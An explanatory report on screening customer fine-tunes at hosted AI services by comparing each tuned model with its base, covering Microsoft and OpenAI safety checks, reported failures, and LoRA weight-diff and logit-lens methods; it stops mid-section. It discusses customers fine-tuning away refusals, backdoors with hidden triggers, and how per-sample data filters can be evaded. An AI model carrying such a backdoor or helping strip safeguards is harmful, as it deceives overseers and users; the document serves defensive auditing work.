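# Screening customer fine-tunes on hosted services by comparing each tuned model with its base

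## Hosted fine-tuning and what a provider could compare

Fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that it takes on a task, format or tone. Several companies sell this as a hosted service. A customer uploads examples, the company trains a private version of one of its models on its own servers, and the customer then sends prompts to that version. If the model is closed, meaning the company does not release its weights, the customer never receives a copy of the tuned version. The company has complete copies of both the base model and the tuned model.

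The company has both the base model and the tuned model, so it could compare them before serving the tuned one. It could run the same text through each and compare their internal activations to look for changes that the customer did not declare or did not notice. Researchers call this kind of internal comparison "model diffing". Output comparison is shallower. It uses only the two models' answers or next-token scores, so it needs no access to the weights.

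### What training changes inside a model

A language model is a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and running the model on new text afterwards, called inference, does not change them. Fine-tuning changes them again, and Microsoft's *AI on Azure 101* distinguishes two ways of doing so: updating all the weights or training an adapter.

Most weights sit in large rectangular grids, or matrices. Take one such matrix, W, with d rows and k columns. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual kind of adapter, freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns, where r is a small number such as 8 or 16. Wherever the base model used W, the tuned model uses

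W′ = W + BA

BA is usually multiplied by a constant. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter with r = 16 holds 131,072, under one per cent of that.

Microsoft uses LoRA on Foundry, its platform for building with AI models. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes the method as approximating the original matrix with a lower-rank one, which is a little misleading because the original matrix W stays unchanged and only the change BA has low rank. Google lets the customer choose an "adapter size", which determines how many parameters the job trains, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. Amazon Bedrock automatically picks a parameter-efficient method for Amazon's own Nova models, according to *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning*, an Amazon article reposted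 by HKU SPACE. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* states that the company updates the model's weights using the customer's examples, but doesn't specify the method.

Adapters are convenient for someone building a check because everything the fine-tuning job changed sits in one small file, and switching that file off restores the base model. Hosts also have commercial reasons to keep the adapter separate from the base. For example, Microsoft's *From fine-tuning to shared serving* introduced a preview in October 2026 that serves several adapters without separate compute for each. A server set up this way can run the same text with the adapter on and then off.

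Weight changes are hard to read directly, though, and much of the interest lies in the activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. The model first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at a position, along with those at earlier positions, works something out, and adds the result back in:

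h(next layer) = h + f

where h is the vector as it arrives and f is the layer's contribution. This running vector is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts it into a score for every item in the vocabulary, and the scores decide which token comes next.

A tuned model begins life as its base, with the same layers and vectors of the same length, so the two residual streams line up. Feed both models the same text, stop at the same layer and the same position, and subtract:

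δ = h(tuned) − h(base)

δ is zero where training made no difference. Elsewhere it has a size and a direction, and an investigator can try to describe the direction in words. Almost any training makes δ slightly nonzero almost everywhere, so its size alone can't show whether a fine-tune is harmful.

### One job, from upload to serving

Microsoft's guide has a toy example that is useful for following a fine-tuning job from start to finish. The customer wants a factual but sarcastic chatbot. The training file contains ten short exchanges in which a user asks a question, such as who discovered Antarctica, and the assistant answers correctly but sarcastically.

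The customer uploads a text file of example exchanges, one per line. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Microsoft recommends hundreds or thousands and accepts files under 512 MB. The service checks the file's format. Data moderation, the automatic search for forbidden content in the examples, also happens near the start of the process.

To create a fine-tuning job on OpenAI's service, a customer must name a base model, a training file and a training method, but does not have to state a purpose. Without a stated purpose, a provider checking for "undeclared" changes has to infer the intended change from the training file. Adding a line to the form that asks for the purpose would take little work.

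Both OpenAI and Microsoft also let a customer further tune a model that the customer has already tuned. The provider can then compare the new model with its immediate parent to see what the latest job changed, or with the provider's original model to see the combined changes from all the tuning jobs. The comparison with the original seems to me essential for deciding whether to serve the model.

Training takes minutes or hours. OpenAI's sample job record is for a fine-tune of GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, with 1,700 tokens of training over ten epochs, or passes over the data. The job took 916 seconds from creation to finish, or about 15 minutes. An hour-long check would add little to the wait for an overnight job, but it would make the customer wait about five times as long for this one.

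The service saves a checkpoint, a fully working copy of the model, at the end of each epoch. OpenAI and Microsoft both keep the last three, and customers can use any of them, so checking only the last one leaves two usable models unexamined. On Foundry, a customer can also pause a job midway, and Microsoft releases the paused checkpoint for deployment only after its safety evaluations are complete. Microsoft could run an internal comparison with the base model at the same stage.

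When an OpenAI fine-tuning job finishes, the customer gets a model name beginning with "ft:" to use in requests like any other model name. Google returns an endpoint, which is an address for sending prompts, and gives each checkpoint its own endpoint. Foundry has a separate deployment step that requires a higher level of permission than training, though a customer can set it to happen automatically.

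The obvious time to compare a tuned model with its base is after training ends and before the model answers its first prompt, when the weights are final and nobody outside the provider has used the model. Google Cloud already lets customers request, in preview, an automatic evaluation that runs as soon as tuning completes. The customer chooses the metrics (the example scores fluency), but the same pipeline could presumably also run a comparison with the base model.

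Foundry deletes a deployment after 15 days without a call but keeps the tuned model, which the customer can redeploy later. Customers can also copy checkpoints from one subscription to another. A provider should therefore attach the result of a check to the model rather than the deployment. It could also recheck stored models when a better method becomes available.

### What only the provider has

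The provider of a closed model holds the base weights, the tuned weights and the training data. The customer has only the data, the tuned model's answers and a few training curves. Foundry reports loss and token accuracy on the training and validation files, and OpenAI advises customers to set aside part of their dataset before training and test on that. Both procedures measure whether the model learned what was in the file, so they would not show the owner of the sarcastic chatbot how it now behaves when someone asks about chest pains. A member of the public who uses the finished product sees only its answers.

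With both sets of weights, the provider can compute δ on any text, including text far from the customer's task. With the training data as well, it can check whether the file explains what it finds. For example, a file of general-knowledge questions with sarcastic answers would explain sarcasm in the tuned model, but not a fondness for one airline. The provider also has the job's settings and random seed, and Microsoft expects a repeat with the same seed and settings to give the same result, with rare exceptions. In principle, then, a provider could drop suspicious examples, train again and see whether the behaviour disappears. If its contracts allow, it could also use other customers' tuned models to get some idea of what an ordinary job looks like.

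A comparison has to work within the location and encryption arrangements that customers choose. Foundry's standard training tier keeps the work in one region, and Google lets customers protect tuning resources with their own encryption keys. The comparison also has to be available wherever training is, and in April 2026 Microsoft (2026) opened training of OpenAI's o4-mini from more than 13 regions. When different companies develop and host a model, as with OpenAI's models on Foundry, they would have to agree on who runs the check and who sees the result.

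The training data is also less informative for some jobs than for others. In supervised fine-tuning, the file contains the answers the model should learn to give, so a reader can inspect them. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a grader, often another model, and the tuned model learns from the scores the grader gives its answers. Reading the file then reveals much less about what the model has learned, which strengthens the case for examining the weights.

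### Three things a check might look for

A customer may deliberately train a model to do what the provider's terms forbid, such as answering requests that the base model refuses. This customer knows what the training did and doesn't want the provider to find out, so a check for misuse has to work against someone who is trying to pass it. If a model fails the check, the provider's natural response is to decline to serve it.

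*Safety weakened by accident.* Suppose a shop trains a model on thousands of support conversations, and in every one of them the assistant does what the user asks. The tuned model may refuse less often, even though nobody intended that. The provider knows roughly what to look for, since its own base model sets the standard, and most customers would welcome the warning. But the provider can also find much of this weakening by simply giving the tuned model test prompts, so comparing the two models' internals is useful here only if it adds something to those tests.

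*Hidden behaviour that the customer did not intend.* Training data can contain things that neither the customer nor the provider looked for, such as a slant towards one product or a false claim repeated often enough for the model to learn it. Whoever supplied the data may also have planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the prompt. OpenAI advises building datasets from historical, expert and logged data, or from a larger model's answers. A file near Foundry's size limit runs to tens of millions of words, which no customer reads in full. Test prompts help only where somebody has already thought of the right question, so I think the case for looking inside the model is strongest here. The customer also wants these problems found, so the most useful result of the check is a report they can act on.

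A provider has to decide which of these it wants before it builds anything, because the choice determines what counts as a mistake. The sarcastic chatbot differs from its base in nearly every answer. Flagging it is a false alarm if the goal is to find misuse, but a customer who wants a full account of what training did should see the sarcasm reported first, and the mistake would be to leave out any other changes.

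### Which services still tune closed models

OpenAI, the best-known seller of hosted fine-tuning, is winding down its self-serve platform, so a screening system built for it now would have very little left to screen. OpenAI closed the platform on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI shuts down their base models, which for most of them is only eight days later. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. GPT-4.1 nano, which OpenAI's guide had listed with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini as open to supervised training, was not on the shutdown list as of mid-November.

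The same models last longer at Microsoft. These are the dates in the retirement schedule that Microsoft had published by June 2026:

| Model on Foundry | Training ends for new customers | Training ends for existing customers | Tuned versions stop running |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 at the earliest | 1 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | 14 October 2026 | 14 April 2027 at the earliest | 14 October 2027 |
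| o4-mini | 16 October 2026 | 16 April 2027 at the earliest | 16 October 2027 |

The dates can change. In February, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) had listed GPT-4o training for existing customers only until the end of September 2026. The post also includes a rare indication of scale, reporting that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through tuned versions of the two GPT-4o models. That is a manageable number of customers to screen, although each may run many jobs.

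Microsoft also lets customers tune GPT-5, but only by reinforcement fine-tuning. In May 2026 it moved this service from private preview to "gated" general availability, so access is still restricted. The base model retires from Foundry on 6 February 2027, and Microsoft's general rule is that training ends no earlier than that. If the June schedule held, GPT-5 is the only closed OpenAI model that a new Foundry customer can tune in December 2026. Because the tuning is by reinforcement, the training file shows less about what the model learned.

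Google lets customers tune Gemini models on its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, part of Google Cloud. Gemini 3.5 Flash is certainly one of them, because Google Cloud's code example uses it, as does Google's training exercise *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, which describes it as lightweight. A secondary summary, StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), also lists Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 2.5 Pro (the "Pro" in the title) and the 2.5 Flash series. Google's simpler developer interface, the Gemini API, stopped offering its last tunable model in May 2025, and Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* sent customers to the cloud platform instead.

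Amazon has the longest list of models that customers can fine-tune. At the end of July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed four of Amazon's own closed text-generating models (Nova 2 Lite, Nova Lite, Nova Micro and Nova Pro), some image and embedding models, and only one closed model from another developer, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. The other seven entries were Llama models, whose weights Meta releases openly. Amazon also runs Nova Forge, a programme for deeper customisation that works only with Nova models, according to VentureBeat.

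So in December 2026 the question mainly concerns Google and Amazon, where new customers can still start fine-tuning, and Microsoft, where most tuned models belong to existing customers.

### Where the host hands over the weights

Refusing to serve a tuned model prevents its use only if the model can't run elsewhere, and many hosts let customers take the model with them. Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* reports that Crusoe, a cloud company, tunes openly released models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma, and returns the result as files that the customer can download and run anywhere. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* likewise offers "custom models you own". If such a host flagged a tuned model and declined to run it, the customer could run it on another machine.

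The host could check the tuned model before releasing its files and withhold them if the check fails. This has limited benefit because the base model is public, so a customer turned away by one host can tune the same base at another or on its own hardware. Customers can do the same if they are blocked by a host that keeps the tuned weights to itself. One such host is Snowflake, a data company that trains open models and keeps both data and weights inside its managed environment, according to its *Cortex Trainingの概要*. Snowflake's customers can also write their own training loop and call the service for the heavy computation, so the host may never receive a training file to compare with the tuned model.

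The check against deliberate misuse weakens. But a customer who wants to know about damaged refusals or a planted backdoor has the same reasons to look as before, and can now look more easily because both sets of weights are available to them. They can run the comparison themselves or hire someone to do it.

Microsoft said at its Ignite conference on 17 November 2026 that it would license the weights of its own MAI models to customers who want to fine-tune them, an arrangement between open and closed release, as reported in The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing*. NetNewsLedger's *Microsoft introduces new AI models for coding and security* (2026) adds that the plan covers certain weights and "trusted customers", with no promise of unrestricted access for everyone. The base model is not public, so a customer whom Microsoft turns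 down cannot simply get it elsewhere. But if a licensed customer trains on its own machines, Microsoft will not hold the tuned weights and cannot compare them with the base unless the licence requires the customer to send them back.

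## What providers already check before and after training

Comparing tuned models with their base adds to checks that providers already run. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025), which proposes an auditing agent for catching deliberate misuse, lists three of these checks: filtering the training data, evaluating the tuned model, and moderating prompts and answers once the model is in use. The first two determine whether the customer gets a model. Microsoft and OpenAI run both in much the same order, but when a customer's file fails, Microsoft gives more detail about why.

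### Microsoft

When the owner of the sarcastic chatbot starts a job on Foundry, Microsoft first scans the training file for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or unfairness. If the scan finds any of these above a set severity, the job fails before training starts. The owner gets a message listing the categories and pays nothing. Some of these details may have changed, because their source, Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, was written when GPT-4o was among the most advanced models customers could tune.

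Microsoft does not give the severity level on that page. Azure Content Safety, its general classifier for harmful text, grades the same four categories from 0 to 7, according to SkillsMP's *azure-ai-fine-tuning*, a reposted guide of uncertain origin for AI assistants that help customers use Foundry. The guide includes a script that runs a rejected file through this classifier to find the rows that caused the rejection. That suggests the scan uses the same scale, but a customer still can't tell where on the scale the limit lies.

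The real messages can be more helpful than the sample in the documentation. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Ayala (2025) quoted a message that included "violence (70)", apparently a count of lines, followed by line numbers. The message was about the validation file, so Microsoft evidently scans that file too. Microsoft also checks image files for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, as Lin (2025) discovered when a job failed (*The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA*).

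The second check comes after training and before the customer can deploy the model. An automated system holds a simulated conversation with the tuned model and scores its answers for the same four kinds of harm. Microsoft says it also tests base models this way. If the rate of harmful answers is above an acceptable level, the customer can't deploy the model, receives a list of the categories that failed, and doesn't pay for the training run.

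Customers cannot change the limits in either check, but they have more control once a model is deployed. Microsoft applies default filters to deployed text models, covering the same four harms as well as protected material and attempts to hijack the model through its prompt, and customers can configure these filters for each deployment. Ayala's organisation had permission to alter the filters and reasonably assumed that this permission might extend to training, but according to the documentation it does not.

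Microsoft evaluates tuned models in a private workspace in the customer's region and keeps only the verdict, deployable or not deployable. This protects the customer's data, but the stored record can't show how close a model came to the limit or whether two versions that both passed behave differently. A provider adding a comparison with the base would want to keep at least a short summary of what changed, and would need terms that allow it.

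### OpenAI

OpenAI also scans training files. Much of what customers know about the scan comes from its rejection message, which many of them have posted on the company's developer forum, including in a 2025 thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*. According to the message, the file either contains "too many examples" that violate OpenAI's usage policies or "attempts to create model outputs" that violate them. The first ground implies that OpenAI tolerates some bad examples, though the message gives no number. The second seems to be a judgement about what the file would teach. The customer does not learn which ground applied, which policy was at issue or which lines to look at.

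After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories. Eight cover hate, threatening harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The other five are instructions for illicit acts, advice that breaks OpenAI's policies, "propaganda" (praise or help for ideologies that its policies exclude), and two grades of sensitive data.

Each category has its own pass threshold, which OpenAI does not publish in its guide. If too many tested examples in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and lists the failed categories in the job record. It suggests customers use the list to decide what to retrain on.

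Several customers have posted logs in which OpenAI's test of the tuned model appears as "refusals_v3", with errors for categories such as hate. Judging by the name, OpenAI sends the model requests it should refuse and counts how often it complies. If so, a model can fail even if its training file contains nothing harmful, because training only on helpful answers may make it refuse less.

OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations. Its evaluation product was due to shut down on 30 November 2026, and OpenAI directs customers to another tool, Promptfoo.

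| | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scan of the training file | Violence, sexual content, self-harm, hate and unfairness; CAPTCHAs in images | Violations of usage policies |
| Severity limit for the file | Fixed; level not stated | "Too many" bad examples; number not stated |
| If the file fails | Job fails without charge; message lists categories, sometimes line numbers | Job fails; message lists neither categories nor lines |
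| Test of the tuned model | Simulated conversation, same four harms | 13 categories |
| Pass mark for the model | Fixed; rate not stated | Fixed for each category; rate not stated |
| If the model fails | No deployment and no charge for training; message lists categories | No deployment; job record lists categories |

Google and Amazon have no column because their safety screening of tuning jobs is unconfirmed, though they may still do it. Google offers automatic evaluation after tuning, but it is optional and the customer picks the metrics, so it doesn't establish that Google screens for safety. These are the two companies where new customers can still readily tune closed models, so anyone judging their services needs to know whether they scan the training file, test the tuned model, and block deployment if it fails.

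Both lists in the table consist mostly of harmful content. Neither covers a bias towards one airline or a false claim learned from the training data. A backdoor could fall under any of the categories, but the test would reveal it only if a test prompt happened to contain the trigger.

### What moderation can see in reinforcement fine-tuning

In a reinforcement fine-tuning file, each example ends with the user's message, so there are no model answers to scan. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives the example of a puzzle that asks for arithmetic signs to be put between the digits 1 to 9 to make 100. The solution is in a separate field that the grader can read.

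OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives a more businesslike example, in which the prompts are questions about a fictional company's security, such as whether it has a dedicated security team. The grader gives half the score for the right label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and half for the explanation, which GPT-4o marks against the company's policy document. A scan of the data file would cover the questions and reference answers but not the marking instructions, which are in the job's configuration.

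OpenAI screens the training file (up to 50,000 examples) and the test file (up to 1,000). Screening begins when the job starts rather than at upload, and a file that passes can be reused in later jobs without another wait. Microsoft described the same process for training files in a 2025 version of its guide. Screening may look for more than harmful content. According to SkillsMP, Foundry can reject prompts that ask a model to show its reasoning step by step, because the moderation system treats them as attempts to extract the model's private reasoning.

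How much a provider can learn from the grader depends on the grader's type. Text comparisons and written instructions for a grading model are easy to read. Microsoft also accepts Python code of up to 256 KB, which takes more effort to understand. In private preview, it offers endpoint graders, where a remote service returns the score, so Microsoft may see the scores but not the rule used to produce them. The screening OpenAI describes applies to the data files. Extending it to grading instructions and code would be a fairly obvious step.

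The provider gets the answers that the model wrote during training, each with its score, which supervised training doesn't produce. OpenAI's guide includes a log from a real 20-step job, and in the step shown, the model produced 501 answers and about 1.7 million tokens of reasoning. A provider could run moderation on the highest-scoring answers, which would show more directly than the prompts do what the grader was rewarding.

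The finished model then goes through the same 13-category test as a supervised one. If a customer pauses a job, OpenAI screens the resulting snapshot before releasing it. Microsoft automatically pauses reinforcement jobs once they have cost $5,000, so the service routinely produces unfinished models, and any new check has to cover them. Unlike in supervised training, OpenAI keeps the three checkpoints with the highest validation scores, which may not be the last three.

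### How the checks fail honest customers

Customers' forum posts show several ways these checks go wrong, but not how often, because people post when a job fails and rarely when it passes. Outsiders also can't inspect the files, so they can't verify a customer's claim that the data is harmless.

Some customers complain that results change while the data stays the same. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer had trained GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into plans for analysing it, and the tuned model failed the safety test. The customer then repeated an older job that had passed, using the same dataset, seed and settings, and that model failed too. A reply in the thread said that OpenAI had released an update to stop this from happening again, which suggests a fault in the service. Without that reply, the failure would have been hard to interpret, because training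 a model to produce a plan for every request might have made it worse at refusing, and the earlier pass might have been the mistake.

The file scan has also produced unexpected results. The customer in *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs* reported that OpenAI was rejecting data it had accepted before. Two jobs submitted at the same time had opposite results, although their data differed only in the label on one type of message. On Foundry, Lin retested image files that had passed a month earlier and found that the scan now misidentified most of them as CAPTCHAs.

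A second group of customers checked their files in advance, and the files still failed. OpenAI offers a public moderation tool that scores text for harmful content, and its support staff recommended it to a researcher in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* for finding problems before submitting a file. Others in that thread had already tried this. One removed the 17 of 900 examples that the tool flagged, and OpenAI still rejected the file. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* had set the tool to an extremely sensitive threshold of 0.001, and it flagged nothing. In *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files*, a customer deleted every example with any flagged category, and the remaining 6 per cent of the dataset also failed.

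*Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* asks whether the fine-tuning scan is stricter than the public tool or adds up risk across the whole file. Nobody from OpenAI answers there. The wording of the rejection message fits the second explanation, since judging what a file would teach could give a different result from judging each line and adding up the results. Foundry customers have run into a similar mismatch. In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, Cohen (2024) describes a file that was rejected for violence although OpenAI's public tool had not flagged it.

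Some of these customers had good reason to include offensive text in their files. The researcher in the older OpenAI thread wanted a model that classifies political discourse, so the examples included crude political posts. A public benchmark of Twitter posts, built for detecting which side a writer takes, also failed the scan. Ayala was building a classifier and couldn't drop the violent examples without defeating its purpose. Both customers included the offensive text for the model to sort, but that apparently had little effect on the scan's result. A person who reviewed the file could probably recognize its purpose in a few minutes. However, the customer in *Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal*, who wanted to build a therapy assistant, found no way to request a review.

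The third kind of failure comes from the safety evaluation itself, not the customer's data. In February 2026, a customer posted a timed log in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. Training took 47 minutes and produced a model. The safety evaluation then hit an internal error, ran again after 11 minutes and a third time half an hour later, and failed. The job's status changed to "failed", although no test had found a problem with the model. Four other customers replied that they had the same problem, some after trying completely different datasets.

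OpenAI restored the service, but the same fault or a similar one returned. In May, *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* described three more lost jobs on two other base models. Its author asked whether the model was usable after such an error and what a customer should do next. In *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, several customers reported errors in individual categories, and one reported them again after OpenAI announced a fix.

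Withholding a model whose test did not finish is the safe choice, but the customer need not lose the whole job. The tuned model already exists when the evaluation begins, so a provider could keep it and repeat the test later without retraining. The same rule would suit a comparison with the base model, which will also sometimes fail to finish.

### What a comparison with the base would add

The file scan also cannot catch every harmful job if it judges samples one at a time, as Davies and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*. They recommend work on defences that consider many samples together. Comparing the tuned model with its base does, in a sense, consider the samples together, because the difference between the two models is the combined result of every example in the file. The provider no longer has to predict what the file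 will teach, but it must find the important changes among the ordinary ones.

A comparison could also help customers whose files look worse than they are. Suppose a provider trained a model on the political researcher's file but didn't release it before comparing it with the base. If the model had learned to sort abusive posts and otherwise behaved as before, the provider could release it. This would mean paying to train some models that nobody can use. The provider would also still have to reject some files outright, because it cannot lawfully store certain material, let alone train on it.

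The gain could be larger for reinforcement fine-tuning, because whatever the model learned from its scores is in the tuned weights. The comparison therefore works even when the customer uses an endpoint grader and the provider can't see the scoring rule.

The post-training test measures how often the tuned model gives harmful answers, but a fixed limit on that rate doesn't show whether tuning raised it. If the limit is 5 harmful answers in 100, a base model that gave 1 and a tuned model that gives 4 would both pass, and the customer would not learn that the rate had quadrupled. Sending the same prompts to both models would reveal the change. This compares only the models' outputs, and it should be easy for Microsoft to add, since it already tests its base models in a similar way.

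Looking inside the models could also suggest new test prompts. For example, an internal difference related to airlines would give an investigator a reason to ask about airlines, which a list of 13 harms would not.

Comparing models' internals could also help explain why a repeated job gets a different test result. When the data-planning customer's old job failed on its second run, OpenAI could have compared the new model with the earlier one that passed. If the two were nearly identical, the test must have changed or broken, and the customer could have stopped searching the dataset for a fault.

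Moderation during use covers one exchange at a time, after the customer has the model, and on Foundry the customer may have adjusted the filters. By comparing the tuned model with its base before release, the provider could learn what to watch for. If a shop's support model had changed in how it handles medical questions, the provider could warn the shop and monitor those conversations more closely.

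## How to compare a tuned model with its base

Most methods for comparing two models produce a list of words. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) breaks several published methods into the same three steps: computing a difference between the models, extracting a few directions from it, and decoding each direction into a token readout. The readout ranks the model's vocabulary by how much the direction raises each token. If training has taught a model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top.

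A provider can compare the two models' weights, activations or next-token scores. None of these comparisons requires the customer's training file or a guess about what the training changed.

### Subtracting the weights

Each layer of a language model has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately. Both parts calculate in hidden units of their own and use a final matrix to add the result to the residual stream:

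h′ = h + W(attention) a

h(next layer) = h′ + W(MLP) m

Here a and m are the hidden-unit values just before their respective final matrices. Petrowitsch and colleagues call these two matrices "writers" because they are the only parts of the layer that add to the residual stream. The layer's other matrices are "readers", which take the residual stream as input.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, take the two writers of every layer and subtract the base model's version from the tuned model's:

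ΔW = W(tuned) − W(base)

That leaves millions of mostly tiny numbers, which nobody can read. The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites them as a sum of simple pieces, largest first:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece works like a rule. The vector v is a pattern over the hidden units, and the product v·m measures how strongly that pattern is present. The singular value σ sets the strength of the response, and u is the direction that the layer then adds to the residual stream. For the same hidden units, the tuned layer therefore writes this much more than the base layer:

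ΔW m = σ₁(v₁·m)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·m)u₂ + …

The provider keeps the u vectors with the largest σ, called the top left singular vectors. These vectors lie in the residual stream, so the model's own output step can turn them into words. The v vectors can't be read this way because they describe hidden units, which have no connection to the vocabulary.

The top pieces should reflect what the customer's examples have in common. At each token of the training data, training changes a matrix by an error signal multiplied by the matrix's input. Changes that recur across thousands of examples add up to a large piece, while unrelated ones stay small or partly cancel. Zhong and Raghunathan show that in the extreme case, where all the training uses one fixed input, the whole difference is a single piece. By the same logic, a file in which every answer is sarcastic should leave sarcasm somewhere in the top few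 directions.

Zhong and Raghunathan keep 20 directions from each writer. Petrowitsch and colleagues keep four but decode each one as both u and −u, since the SVD doesn't determine the sign (flipping both u and v leaves the piece unchanged). This gives 512 readouts for a 32-layer model. Researchers testing the method know which word they are looking for and can check its rank, but a provider doesn't, so a person or a language model has to read the lists and group related words.

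Subtracting the base weights from the tuned weights makes sense only if each row and column means the same thing in both models. On a hosted service they do, because the provider's own training code produced the tuned weights from the base. The provider also has to check which matrices its adapters change. If they change only the reader matrices, the writer matrices are identical in both models, so ΔW is zero and there is nothing to decode.

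### The shortcut for adapters

When the customer's training produced an adapter, the provider already has the difference: ΔW = BA, times the adapter's constant. Multiplying B and A out and decomposing the full grid would waste most of the work, since the product of two matrices of rank r has at most r nonzero pieces. *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* (2026) gives the shorter route:

1. Factor each thin matrix into one with perpendicular columns of length 1 and a small r-by-r matrix (a QR factorisation): B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂.
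2. Multiply the two small matrices to get the core, M = R₁R₂ᵀ, which has only r rows and r columns.
3. Decompose the core: M = U′ΣV′ᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values.
4. Carry the result back to full size: U = Q₁U′ and V = Q₂V′.

The columns of U are the directions to decode. This is not an approximation. Substituting the factors gives

BA = Q₁R₁R₂ᵀQ₂ᵀ = (Q₁U′) Σ (Q₂V′)ᵀ

and the columns of Q₁U′ and Q₂V′ are still perpendicular and of length 1, which is all that an SVD requires. *W2T* (2026) has the full proof that this route and a direct SVD agree, apart from rounding.

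The shortcut greatly reduces both computation and memory use. According to *Post-Optimization Adaptive Rank Allocation for LoRA* (2026), the work for a direct SVD of a d-by-k matrix grows as dk² (where d is the longer side), while the work for the shortcut grows as dr² + kr² + r³. With d and k at 4,096 and r at 16, that is about 69 billion operations against 2.1 million. These counts leave out constant factors, so the speed-up on a real machine will differ. *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026) reports that keeping the small factors instead of the full matrices cut the memory needed to analyse one adapter from several gibibytes to a few tens of mebibytes.

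A tiny adapter with r = 1 shows the whole procedure. Let B be the column (3, 4) and A the row (1, 0). Their product is

BA = [3 0; 4 0]

with 3 and 0 in the top row and 4 and 0 in the bottom row. The column (3, 4) has length 5, so Q₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and R₁ = 5. The row (1, 0) already has length 1, so Q₂ = (1, 0) and R₂ = 1. The core is the single number 5 × 1 = 5, and its decomposition is trivial. The singular value is 5, the direction u is (0.6, 0.8) and the input pattern v is (1, 0).

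You can check the result by putting any hidden-unit values through the adapter. For m = (2, 7), BA gives (6, 8), which is 10 times (0.6, 0.8). The 10 is the singular value, 5, times the component of m along v, which is 2. The 7 has no effect because it is perpendicular to v. Every input to this adapter gives a multiple of (0.6, 0.8). If the adapter's constant were 2, the singular value would be 10 and the direction would stay the same.

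The shortcut also works when a customer has tuned a model twice and the provider wants to compare the result with the original base. The total change is B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Placing B₁ and B₂ side by side, and A₁ above A₂, makes one adapter of rank 2r whose product is exactly this sum, so the same four steps apply. The provider has to subtract the full matrices if it didn't keep the first adapter or if training updated all the weights.

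### From a direction to words

A model gets its final vocabulary scores by normalising the residual stream and multiplying it by a matrix W(U), which has one row for each item. The logit lens applies this last step early, to a vector from the middle of the model, as though the remaining layers didn't exist:

score(x) = W(U) norm(√d x/|x|)

Here d is the number of entries in the residual stream, and the rescaling gives x the length of a typical activation. Petrowitsch and colleagues always use the base model's normalisation and W(U), so that a change to the tuned model's output step cannot affect the readout.

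Suppose the two-number model above has three vocabulary items, "whale" with the vector (0.6, 0.8), "sea" with (1, 0) and "invoice" with (0.8, −0.6). Leaving out the rescaling, which multiplies every score by the same amount, the direction (0.6, 0.8) scores as follows:

- whale: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1
- sea: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6
- invoice: 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0

The readout is "whale, sea, invoice", which suggests that training taught the model something about whales. With the opposite direction, −u, the scores are −1, −0.6 and 0, so "invoice" comes first although the direction has nothing to do with invoices. Every readout has a top entry, even if the direction means nothing, so a reader should look for several related words in a list, or the same theme in several layers, before drawing a conclusion.

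The logit lens works well near the end of a model and often badly before that. Each layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next layer, and only the last layers have to line up with the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to correct for this. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Each entry gives how much one number in the final residual stream moves when one number at an earlier layer moves slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many texts and positions:

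J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t)

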